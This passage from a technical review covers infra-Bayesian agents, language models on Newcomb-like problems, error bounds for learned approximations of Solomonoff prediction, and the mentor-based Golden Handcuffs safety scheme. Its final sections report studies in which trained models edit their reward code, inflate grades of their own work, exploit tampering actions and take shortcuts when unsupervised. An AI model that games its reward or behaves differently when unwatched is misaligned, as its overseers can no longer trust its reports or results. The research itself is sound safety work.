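The conclusion that learning leads to the best policy therefore needs the added assumption that rewards depend only on the agent's actions, not on how likely it was to take them. One remedy is to learn the value of whole policies instead of individual actions. Bell and colleagues cite earlier models in which such learners come to choose as evidential decision theory recommends, but say it is not yet clear how practical this approach is.

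### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is a theory for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment. A hypothesis in this theory can be a whole set of environments, such as all those where a slot machine pays out between 30% and 70% of the time. The truth can lie in that set even if the agent could never describe it exactly. The agent doesn't assign probabilities within the set. It judges each policy by the value it guarantees, which is its value in the worst environment in the set, and picks the policy with the highest guarantee:

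$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{(\lambda,\mu,b)\in\Psi(\pi)}\big(\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b\big)$$

Here $f$ is the total reward, $\mu$ gives the probabilities of possible histories in one environment, and $\Psi(\pi)$ is the set for policy $\pi$. At the start, $\lambda$ can be 1 and $b$ can be 0.

The offset $b$ matters when the agent learns. An observation can change which environment is the worst, and the agent might then abandon a plan that was best before the observation. To prevent this, the agent uses $b$ to account for what it would have earned if the observation had been different. Suppose that in one environment a coin lands heads with probability 0.4, and the agent's plan would earn 0.5 after tails. If the coin lands heads, the agent adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to $b$ for that environment and multiplies whatever it earns from then on by 0.4. It then rescales all its values in the same way. If each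 set contains a single environment, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

### The 2026 implementation

For years almost all work on infra-Bayesianism was theoretical. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first working infra-Bayesian agent. The agent handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no states, so its actions don't affect the situation it faces next. It behaved identically to a Bayesian agent when given the same hypotheses and no sets of probability distributions for which to plan for the worst case.

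In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds \$1 and the opaque box \$10 or nothing. The predictor reads the agent's policy. With accuracy $\alpha$, it predicts one box with probability $p(2\alpha-1)+(1-\alpha)$, so the agent's expected reward is

$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\,]+(1-p)$$

The expected payoff rises with $p$ if the predictor's accuracy $\alpha$ is above 0.55. The agent chose optimally, taking one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. At 90% accuracy, taking one box is worth \$9 on average and taking both is worth \$2.

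Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and the worst-case rule had no uncertainty to act on. The agent succeeded because it compared whole policies, and an ordinary expected-reward maximizer that compared policies would make the same choice. The experiment therefore does not show whether an infra-Bayesian agent could learn to take one box where Bell and colleagues' learners fail.

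The worst-case rule makes a difference when the agent doesn't know the odds. In one test, the first of two slot machines pays \$1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change at every step, perhaps adversarially. The second machine guarantees an average of at least \$0.40 per play and the first only \$0.30, so the agent always plays the second, even if the first keeps paying more. At worst it earns an average of \$0.30 less per play than it could have. A Bayesian agent that is certain the first machine is better may earn \$0.50 less. But Aryal and colleagues chose that belief to show how much the prior matters, and they acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would play the second machine too.

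In another test, one machine gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better machine also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The agent assigns probabilities to which machine is better, but not to whether the world is risky. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always take the action that looks best. Regret is again the shortfall from the best informed policy.

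| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent learns which machine pays more often and then avoids it. This protects it from a badly wrong prior in a risky world, but loses it 0.4 points per play in a safe one. A regret of 39.6 in a safe world is therefore equivalent to playing the worse machine 99 times. A Bayesian agent with an accurate prior does as well in the risky worlds and much better in the safe ones.

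The agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of plays, and Aryal and colleagues have yet to extend the theory to decisions with several steps or to large sets of hypotheses. The theory's guarantee also depends on an assumption, weaker than the one it replaces, that the true environment is in the set. A set wide enough to reliably contain the true environment may make the agent very cautious.

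### What language models say

Language models resemble the person in the classical puzzle more than Bell and colleagues' learners do, because their training data includes discussions of the problem and they can reason about it. In December 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. They found that more capable models, and in particular those better at decision theory, were more likely to favour taking only one box.

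The dataset has since grown into a benchmark called DTBench. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which random guessing scores 40%. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of these right.

Another 130 questions ask for the model's own view, and these are harder to interpret. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of an Anthropic model's safety documentation, quotes one in which an assistant notices that a learning program will make an AI agent behave more as causal decision theory recommends. The question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. "No" counts as the causal answer, but someone who rejects causal decision theory could easily give it.

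*Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* describes an informal test of seven models in early 2026. All seven said they would take one box, whereas the most common choice in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers was to take both, at about 39%. When the prize in the opaque box was cut from \$1 million to \$1,001, two of the six models that still answered switched to both boxes. The post treats switching as a sign that a model wasn't reasoning from principle, but with these prizes, evidential decision theory recommends one box only if the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the expected value is about \$991 for one box and \$1,010 for both. Grok worked out these figures and still chose one box.

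### What they choose

A model that endorses one-boxing may not act on that view. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a June 2025 post, mentions pilot results in which models were less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves in the prisoner's dilemma than to endorse one-boxing, although the two problems have the same structure.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of choice more systematically. They had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, told each one how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude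 Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of samples, and then less and less as similarity rose further.

The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own payoff and rarely the total for both players, which fits evidential reasoning better than kindness. But Gemini and Claude also responded to similarity scores that were pure noise, and three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. So a model's choice can depend on the mention of similarity as well as on how similar the players are.

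These are choices in a described game, and the model's score has no effect on it. In training, the payoffs determine which behaviour the model repeats. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) describes training the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against itself. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 2 and the other loses 1. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses, and the researchers scored each one by its average result against the other 15. Training reinforced the responses that scored above the group's average.

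Suppose 12 of the 16 responses cooperate. Each cooperator averages 0.47 points and each defector 1.6. Defectors score higher in any mix, so training reinforces defection until every response defects and scores 0, although each would score 1 if all cooperated. Bell and colleagues' theorem gives the same result for value-based learners, because defecting is the only ratifiable policy against a copy. The theorem doesn't cover Kimi's training, which adjusted its policy directly.

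The training also changed Kimi's answers about decision theory in the abstract. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely as before to call causal decision theory correct. On the DTBench questions about its own views, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal and two changed from causal to evidential.

The researchers designed the training to produce this effect with few resources, and they think developers are very unlikely to train on anything so close to a prisoner's dilemma between copies. Ordinary training with several agents might push much less strongly towards causal reasoning, though there could be far more of that training. Developers might also be able to reverse the effect with further training. The researchers had no good estimate of its size in practice.

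## 2024–2026: Guarantees for learned approximations of the ideal predictor

Developers train a model like Kimi K2.6 to predict text before they train it on payoffs, and real systems come closest to Solomonoff's ideal predictor in that first stage. Recent theorems show how much of the ideal predictor's accuracy a network keeps if it has learned to imitate that predictor almost perfectly, and what happens when an agent plans with such a network.

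### Why training on prediction leads to a mixture

Suppose a network trains on many short sequences of coin tosses. Half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, with no labels showing which coin produced which sequence. The network predicts each toss, and its penalty, called the log loss, is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the result that came up.

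The network minimizes its average loss by matching the frequencies in the training data. Half of all first tosses are heads, so it should initially assign heads a probability of 0.5. Of the sequences that begin with a head, 68% continue with another, so it should assign 0.68 after one head, and 0.76 after two. A Bayesian mixture that gives the two coins equal weight makes the same predictions. The network's parameters stay fixed while it processes a new sequence, but its predictions change as if it were updating by Bayes' rule.

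The same holds for any collection of sources. If $\xi$ is the mixture of all sources, weighted by how often each appears in training, then the average loss of a predictor $\rho$ on a whole sequence is

$$H(\xi)+\mathrm{KL}(\xi,\rho)$$

where $H(\xi)$, the entropy of the mixture, is a loss that no predictor can avoid. The rest is the training error, usually written $\eta$. It is zero only if the network predicts exactly as the mixture does. Getting there requires a network that can represent the mixture and a training method that finds it.

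### Training on random programs

If the training sequences come from random computer programs, the mixture becomes the universal prior. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) fed random bits to a universal machine as its program, so a program of $\ell$ bits had probability $2^{-\ell}$, its weight in the universal prior. Because some programs never stop, they limited the programs' length, running time and output length. They proved that as these limits and the amount of data grow, the frequencies in the data converge to the universal prior. A network trained on the data would also converge to it if the network had enough capacity and training succeeded, but they call these assumptions unrealistic.

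Most random programs print nothing of interest. Grau-Moya and colleagues proved that sampling can favour interesting programs without losing universality, as long as every possible beginning of a program keeps some probability. In their programming language, this sampling produced 137 times as many interesting programs. The new distribution is still a universal prior, but for a different universal machine, and the choice of machine can determine how well AIXI acts.

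Researchers trained several kinds of network on 64 million sequences of up to 256 symbols. Nobody can compute the ideal predictor's loss on such data, so they compared the networks' losses with a loose upper bound on it, calculated from the programs that had produced the sequences. Every network's loss was below the bound, and larger networks did better.

Prediction suffix trees allow a stricter test, because context-tree weighting, the method inside MC-AIXI-CTW, gives the exact Bayesian answer for data from these sources. After training on such data, the largest transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) matched the exact answer. But the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. Older recurrent networks called LSTMs did better. Training on random programs also made transformers slightly more accurate on 15 algorithmic tasks,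 such as reversing a string. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their networks have the universality of Solomonoff's predictor.

### Small on average, large in one environment

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (October 2026), Li and Teng worked out how a small training error affects accuracy. They measure the squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities, summed over all possible next symbols and over the whole sequence. In this setting, an environment produces symbols but receives no actions.

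Averaged over environments according to their weights in the mixture, a predictor with training error $\eta$ has at most $0.69\,\eta$ more squared error than the exact mixture. In a single environment of weight $w$, its total squared error is at most about

$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac1w+\frac{\eta}{w}\right)$$

The first term is the usual error from learning which environment is true. Under the universal prior, an environment whose shortest program has $K$ bits has a weight of about $2^{-K}$, so the two terms are of order $K$ and $\eta\,2^K$. If $\eta$ is 0.001 and $K$ is 20, then, ignoring constants, the ideal predictor's error is about 20, and the approximation adds up to 1,049.

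The two results are compatible because such an environment has about a millionth of the total weight. A penalty of 1,049 there adds only 0.001 to the average.

The average error stays low because the mixture's prediction is itself an average. Suppose two environments are equally likely, and the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.8 in one and 0.2 in the other. The mixture predicts 0.5, so its squared error relative to the true probability is 0.09 in both. A predictor that outputs 0.6 has squared errors of 0.04 and 0.16, which average 0.10. The increase of 0.01 is the squared distance between 0.6 and 0.5, and it does not depend on how far apart the environments' probabilities are.

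### Making a good predictor fail

Li and Teng build a predictor that incurs a penalty this large in a single environment. For example, the environment might print one particular string and then zeros forever, and the mixture might give that string a probability of $2^{-20}$. The predictor matches the exact mixture except for the 1,048 predictions just after this string, which are 50–50 guesses.

This raises the training loss by less than 0.001 bits, because each guess adds at most one bit and only one sequence in 1,048,576 begins with the string. But in the chosen environment the string always appears and the next symbol is always 0, so each guess has a squared error of 0.5, and the total is 524.

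For the universal prior, Li and Teng also need strings that are about as improbable as the environments that print them. They consider strings of $m$ ones, a zero and then any $m$ bits. There are $2^m$ of these strings and fewer than $2^m$ programs shorter than $m$ bits, so at least one string has no program that short. Its probability under the universal prior is then about as low as the weight of the environment that prints it and continues with zeros. Since $m$ can be any whole number, the penalty reaches the order of $\eta\,2^K$ in infinitely many environments.

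An approximation therefore keeps the universal predictor's accuracy on average, with a small measurable loss, but the loss in any one complex environment can be very large. Li and Teng think this helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, and badly on some rare tasks. This explanation is plausible, but they constructed the failing predictor on purpose. Their result shows that a low training loss cannot rule out such failures, but it does not show how often training produces them.

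They suggest changing what training minimizes. If training minimizes the average square of a sequence's log loss, for example, the penalty in a single environment grows only like $\sqrt{\eta/w}$, plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. With the numbers above, $\sqrt{\eta/w}$ is about 32, compared with 1,049 before, though the two figures are not directly comparable because $\eta$ now measures the shortfall on the new objective.

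### Testing on a different mix of tasks

Between the average and the single environment lies the case where a predictor trains on one mix of environments and faces another. Suppose no environment is more than $C$ times as common in the new mix as it was in training. Li and Teng proved that the average squared error is then higher than that of the ideal predictor for the new mix by at most

$$(\ln 2)\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C}+\sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2$$

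Suppose one training sequence in 10,000 comes from medical records, and a hospital then uses the model only on medical records. $C$ is 10,000, and with $\eta$ at 0.001 the bound is 32. If the developers raise the share of medical records to 1% and reach the same training error, $C$ falls to 100 and the bound to 5.8. The difference between the training mix and the hospital's data accounts for 4.6 of that 5.8, so the bound would still be 4.6 with no training error.

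The formula also covers fine-tuning, in which developers train an already trained model further on new tasks. If half of the new training data repeats the old mix, $C$ is 2 and the bound is about 0.76 for both the old and the new tasks.

Changing the universal machine is another such shift. It hardly matters for the ideal predictor, but it matters more for an approximation. If two machines' program lengths differ by at most seven bits, $C$ can be as large as $4^7$, or 16,384. The bound is then about 10 for the ideal predictor and 42 for an approximation with a training error of 0.001, because the training error is multiplied by $C$.

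A network trained on finite data may give zero probability to something that can happen but never appeared in that data, which makes its KL divergence from the mixture infinite. Li and Teng avoid this by measuring the training error as squared error too. The part of the error due to limited data then shrinks exponentially as the number of training sequences grows, provided that the test sequences are no longer than those in training.

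### When the agent chooses where to be tested

A passive predictor has no influence on which sequences it receives, but when an agent uses the predictor to plan, the agent's actions determine which predictions matter. Suwandi's *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, also from October 2026, extended Li and Teng's analysis to this case.

Suwandi distinguishes the policy that collected the training data from the policy the agent later follows. Let $\kappa$ be the largest factor by which the later policy makes any combination of history and action more common than it was in training. If the data-collecting policy took some action in 1% of episodes and the agent always takes it, $\kappa$ is 100.

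Rare environments and rare actions can compound. Suppose a self-driving car trains in a simulator in which one episode in 100 has an icy road, and the training policy brakes hard in one episode in 100. The network sees hard braking on ice in only one episode in 10,000, so large errors there barely affect its training loss. In a single environment, the penalty can be of order $\kappa\,\eta\,2^K$. With $\kappa$ at 100 and the earlier numbers, that is about 105,000. Each step adds at most 2 to the squared error, so the error could reach that size only in an episode of more than 52,000 steps.

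The two factors multiply only if the agent can tell which environment it is in before making the prediction. If nothing in the car's history has revealed the ice, the network only has to predict the average result of hard braking, which occurred in one episode in 100. Suwandi gives the exact factor for the environment as its current probability divided by its prior weight $w$, so the factor starts at 1 and reaches $1/w$ only when the agent is certain it is in that environment.

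Suwandi also shows that computable predictors can incur the full penalty, up to a constant factor, so the problem doesn't come from comparing the network with something incomputable. It is still an open question whether limiting the running time or the training method would reduce the penalty.

### How far a plan's value can be off

An agent that plans needs accurate values more than accurate predictions. Scale the total reward of an episode to lie between 0 and 1, and call a situation poorly covered if the agent's policy makes it more than $c$ times as common as it was in training. Suwandi proved that the network misjudges the value of a policy, compared with the exact mixture, by at most

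$$\delta(c)+\sqrt{\frac{(\ln 2)\,c\,\eta}{2}}$$

where $\delta(c)$ is the chance that the policy enters a poorly covered situation at any time in the episode. For a chance of 0.02, a $c$ of 100 and a training error of 0.0001, the bound is 0.02 + 0.059, or about 0.08. One may choose any $c$ of at least 1. A higher $c$ makes fewer situations count as poorly covered but increases the second term.

If the bound is 0.08 for every policy, an agent that follows the policy its network rates highest loses at most 0.16 compared with the best policy under the exact mixture. That policy may still be poor if the mixture comes from a bad prior.

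Both terms are necessary. Suppose the training policy always took a safe action that succeeds half the time, and never tried another that succeeds 90% of the time. The network can fit its training data perfectly and still predict that the untried action succeeds only 10% of the time. The agent then chooses the safe action, and its probability of success is 0.4 lower than it could have been.

A planner can also favor an action because its network overrates it. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons 20 times and then either wins or loses. Every sequence has a 50% chance of winning, except pressing the left button 20 times, which has a 25% chance. The network wrongly gives that sequence a 75% chance. If the training policy pressed buttons at random, it produced that sequence about once in a million episodes, so the mistake adds less than a millionth of a bit to the training error. The planner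 chooses exactly this sequence because the network gives it the highest chance of winning. The bound still holds, since with $c = 2^{20}$ it comes to 0.52, and the network's true error about this sequence is 0.5.

### Golden Handcuffs

One response is to make the agent wary of anything new. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, proposed a variant of AIXI that does this with the help of mentors, who can be people or trusted programs. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's hypotheses also allow a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number. An agent used to rewards near the top of that range has little to gain from a novel plan and a great deal to lose. At each step it does the following, unless a mentor is already in charge:

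1. With a small probability, it hands control to a randomly chosen mentor for a long stretch.
2. If it hasn't done so and the best value it expects is −1 or less, it lets a mentor choose this one action. Values lie between $-L$ and 1.
3. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected value, as AIXI would.

The safety theorem uses the same kind of threat as a dogmatic prior. Take any event that a short program can recognize and that has never happened. Among the agent's hypotheses is one in which the world behaves as usual until the event first happens and then gives a reward of $-L$ forever. No experience can refute it before the event. If the event has just happened and the agent gives this hypothesis a probability of $2^{-20}$, then with $L=2^{21}$ the best value it can expect is about

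$$1-2^{21}\times2^{-20}=-1$$

so a mentor takes over. The agent also foresees this drop in value, so it will not choose an action that completes the event in the first place. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that if $L$ is at least $2^{K(E)+c_0}$, where $K(E)$ is the length of the shortest program that recognizes the event $E$ and $c_0$ is a fixed constant, the agent never triggers $E$ until a mentor has done so. The protection weakens each time the event recurs.

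The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor, leaving out mentors it almost never picks. For any small $\epsilon$, the agent's prospects may be worse than that mentor's by $\epsilon$ or more at some steps, but the expected number of such steps among the first $T$ grows more slowly than $T^{2/3+\epsilon}$, so the fraction of such steps goes to zero. Like Mentee, the agent leaves all deliberate exploration to its mentors.

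It can take a very long time to become independent. In the theorem, the probability of handing over at step $t$ is $t^{-1/3}$, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the mentor then stays in charge for about $17\ln t$ steps. Around step one million, mentors would be in control about 70% of the time, and around step one trillion about 4%. The handovers for safety come on top of this. Their expected number is at most

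$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\ln\frac1w$$

however long the agent lives. With $L=2^{20}$, a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a true environment of weight $2^{-20}$, that is about 1.5 billion steps. Guarding against more complicated events requires a larger $L$, and each additional bit doubles this limit.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several drawbacks. The agent is incomputable, and because it cannot tell good novelty from bad, it may be unable to achieve anything its mentors could not. The guarantee also depends on the mentors, who must never cause the event themselves. Finally, the agent might build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who takes over later could be unable to stop that successor.

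### Handcuffs with a learned predictor

A real version of this agent would have to estimate its values with a trained network, and Suwandi examined how this would affect the decision to hand over. Let $b$ be the largest value of the earlier bound over the policies the agent considers. Because returns now range from $-L$ to 1, the estimated value can be off by at most $(L+1)\,b$. Assuming exact planning, the real agent therefore makes the same decision as the ideal agent if the ideal value is more than $(L+1)\,b$ from the threshold.

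This condition is hard to meet. No value exceeds 1 and the threshold is −1, so the value of an agent that should keep control is at most 2 above the threshold. With $L=2^{20}$, the guarantee can apply to such an agent only if $b$ is below about two millionths. Even if the training data covered every policy perfectly, that would require a training error of about $10^{-11}$ bits.

Suwandi also gives a cautious rule that raises the threshold by $(L+1)\,b$, so the agent never misses a handover that the ideal agent would make. But if $b$ is larger than two millionths, the raised threshold is above 1, and the agent hands over at every step.

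The guarantee also weakens in unusual situations, where the override matters most. After a history that had probability $p$ in training, the error for the rest of the episode can be as large as $\eta/p$, and there is no bound if the history never arose in training. For example, if $\eta$ is 0.0001 and the situation arose in one training episode in 1,000, the error can reach 0.1 bits. The bound on the error in a policy's value then rises from 0.006 to 0.19, even with perfect coverage from there on.

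Even if the learned agent made every handover at the right time, it could still fail where the ideal agent succeeds. Suppose action A succeeds in one world and fails in another, action B does the reverse, and the two worlds are equally likely. The ideal agent is indifferent and happens to choose A. The learned agent chooses B because its network overrates B very slightly. Neither agent is close to handing over, yet in the first world the ideal agent always succeeds and the learned one always fails. Reducing the training error doesn't remove this difference unless the error reaches exactly zero.

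Suwandi points out that this does not contradict Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem, which is about the exact agent. But although the handovers carry over to an approximate agent, the safety theorem does not automatically carry over with them. It also needs an assumption about the agent's actions between handovers, and nobody has yet found a suitable one.

### Whether any real model qualifies

All the bounds that use $\eta$ assume a known upper limit on it, but no such limit is known for any deployed model. $\eta$ is the difference between the model's loss, which developers can measure, and the ideal mixture's loss. For the universal prior, the ideal loss is incomputable. For internet text, the mixture itself is unclear because nobody has a good definition of the separate tasks that make it up.

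The error can be measured when the exact answer is known. In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) describe networks trained on sequences from a coin whose bias changes at unknown times. Over 256 tosses, the networks' loss was within about 0.01 nats (0.014 bits) of the exact Bayesian method's. Even with an error this small, Li and Teng's bound would be about 16,000 for an environment with a millionth of the weight. The bound is uninformative in that case, because the squared error over 256 symbols cannot exceed 512.

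For the universal prior, no single computable predictor can keep its training error below a fixed limit for sequences of every length, though a guarantee for one fixed length is still possible. Suwandi's proof describes a sequence that always continues with the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or with either symbol if the probabilities are nearly equal. Because the predictor is computable, the sequence is too, so the universal prior gives it some positive weight $w$. The training error then grows by at least $0.68\,w$ bits per symbol on average.

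Real networks also lose access to earlier input. Suppose a coin toss determines the first of two symbols, and the second always repeats the first. A model that no longer has access to the first symbol predicts the second with one full bit more loss on average than the ideal predictor, however long it trains. Language models have a limited context window, so their error can't fall below some minimum on long enough texts.

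The indirect evidence is mixed. Genewein and colleagues report that Chinchilla, a language model trained only on text, compressed image data to 48% of its original size, compared with 62% for the image format PNG. They take this as a sign that such models have learned general patterns. But they cite tests in which leading language models systematically violated a condition that Bayesian predictors must meet, and they call the gap to the ideal "still large today". *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) adds that good compression is weak evidence, because any sufficiently general predictor should exploit statistical regularities, and doing so does not show that it weighs programs by their length.

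For agents, the guarantees also require that whoever chose the actions in the training data knew nothing relevant beyond what the data record. Transcripts of human experts often don't meet this condition. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug only after a blood test that the transcripts leave out. A model trained on these transcripts learns that patients who get the drug usually turn out to have the disease. When the model prescribes the drug itself, it may take its own prescription as evidence that the patient is ill. Genewein and colleagues call such mistakes causal delusions and argue that avoiding them requires training in which the model acts and sees the consequences.

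## 2024–2026: Reward tampering in trained agents

A model that learns from the results of its actions may find that some of them raise its reward without getting the task done. An ideal agent offered a delusion box tampers whenever that brings the most reward, but a trained agent may not. Suppose the task earns 10 points and tampering earns 12. The ideal agent tampers, while a trained agent may learn to tamper or may never discover tampering and keep doing the task. If tampering earns only 3 points, the ideal agent does the task, but a trained agent can still get stuck tampering. Since 2024, researchers have observed all three outcomes in trained agents.

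### Models that control their own reward

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. It could gain reward in early tasks by agreeing with a user's politics, and in later ones by altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that calculated its reward. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000.

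An ideal reward-maximizer would have edited its reward code in every trial, but the model left it unedited in more than 99.8% of them. Worryingly, training on mild gaming sometimes led to a much more serious kind that nobody had rewarded.

Tampering is far easier for a model that grades its own work. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first prove when an ideal agent would tamper. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. One action always produces a reward of 1 and is always available, while honest work earns at most $r$ on average, with $r$ below 1. If $Q^*$ is the highest total of discounted rewards the agent can expect after an action, then

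$$Q^*(\text{tamper})-Q^*(\text{work})\ge 1-r$$

An agent that always tampers gets the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If a step of honest work earns $r$, an agent that does it loses at least $1-r$ and can never make up the loss later, however patient it is. For example, if honest work earns 0.2, the agent loses at least 0.8 with each step of it.

The experiments used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for classifying film reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and writing one-sentence summaries of news stories. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In the control runs, the model's reward was its true score. In the "honest" runs, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "self-grade" runs, the model's grade for its own answer was the reward.

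Llama's reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 in the self-grade runs, although its true score was about 0.05. In the control runs, both were about 0.20. On average, self-grading models overrated their summaries by about 0.92 and their film-review answers by only 0.20. Models in the honest runs, where the grade did not affect the reward, also overrated their summaries, by about 0.55. Making the grade count toward the reward therefore accounts for only about 0.37 of the 0.92.

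Unlike the models that neglected their task, Mistral still got 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades. This is compatible with the theorem, because a correct answer receives the same reward as nonsense if both get the top grade. Models also need almost no exploration to learn to inflate their grades, since every answer comes with a grade and training can reinforce slightly higher ones from the first round.

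### Old safety games, played in text

An agent in a larger environment has to find an exploit before it can use it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted a set of small grid games from 2017 so that language models could play them as text. In some of the games, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. The prompts showed the grid and the available actions but did not explain the goal or the rewards. Four models each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps.

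One of the games contains something very like a delusion box. The agent is supposed to keep tomatoes watered and gets reward for those that look watered, but stepping on a certain square makes all of them look watered. The observed reward can reach about 55, and the hidden score can reach about 15.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
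| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |

Three of the models got more reward than their watering had earned, but even GPT-5-mini got only about a quarter of what was available. The models mostly missed an exploit that would have increased their reward. We also cannot tell from the scores whether a model stepped on the square on purpose. Qwen3-235B-Instruct may have refused to tamper, or may never have found out that it could.

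In another game, taking a shortcut reduces the observed reward only if a supervisor is present, but always reduces the hidden score. All four models usually took the shortcut, whether or not the supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 in observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden score. An ideal reward-maximizer would have earned more observed reward by taking the longer route whenever the supervisor was present.

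A model could also behave well by accident. In a game about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an excellent hidden score of 41.3, but its reasoning showed that it had walked into the shutdown square because it thought the square was an item to collect.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller Qwen models, of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the games' rewards. Observed reward rose, but the hidden score did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to a lack of exploration, arguing that a model that is fairly competent from the start soon finds a behaviour that earns reward and stops trying others. Larger models, prompts to explore and bonuses for varied behaviour did not solve the problem.

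However, exploration can only be part of the answer. It helps if a safer strategy also earns more observed reward, but in the supervisor game, an agent that explored thoroughly would learn to use the shortcut only when nobody was watching.

### A reward with a ceiling

In these experiments, the reward gives an ideal agent a good reason to misbehave. One suggested remedy is to cap how much the agent can gain. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a capped reward and found that agents can ruin their performance by tampering even when doing the task would yield more reward.

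The main game, DoorKey, takes place on a small grid. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step $t$ gives a reward of $1-0.9t/640$, so a typical shortest solution of 17 steps gives about 0.98.

To help it learn, the agent also has three artificial needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. Each starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step up to a maximum of 1, and falls when the agent does the relevant thing. The total drive $D$ is the sum of the squares of the needs, and the agent's extra reward at each step is the amount by which $D$ falls. Over $T$ steps, everything in between cancels out:

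$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le D_0=3\times0.5^2=0.75$$

So no agent can collect more than 0.75 from its needs, with or without discounting. Metoyer then added a tampering action that sets all three needs to zero. Taking it at the start earns the full 0.75 at once, but taking it again earns only as much as the needs have risen since.

An agent that never reaches the goal gets at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and found a solution to each that earned more than 0.75 at every growth rate used in training. When the tampering action was available, the best plans used it once or twice, still reached the goal, and earned at least 1.46 after discounting. An ideal agent that knew the layout would therefore tamper briefly and then do the task.

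The trained agents rarely solved the game. They used PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, and trained for two million steps. The table shows how many of 20 runs learned to solve it. Normalization, a common setting, rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

| Game | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Solved with tampering action | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
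| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 | 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 | 11 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 | 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 | 20 |

In total, agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with the tampering action, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, the agent fetches a key, unlocks a door and picks up a ball.

In DoorKey the agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so it would be misleading to say that they learned to tamper. A random agent would choose the tampering action on 14% of steps, and these agents chose it on 6% to 27%, depending on the settings. They usually picked up the key but opened the door in only about one episode in six, and then wandered until time was nearly up. When Metoyer replayed the trained agents, they collected at least 93% of the possible reward from their needs, but their total reward was less than half of what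 the best plans earned.

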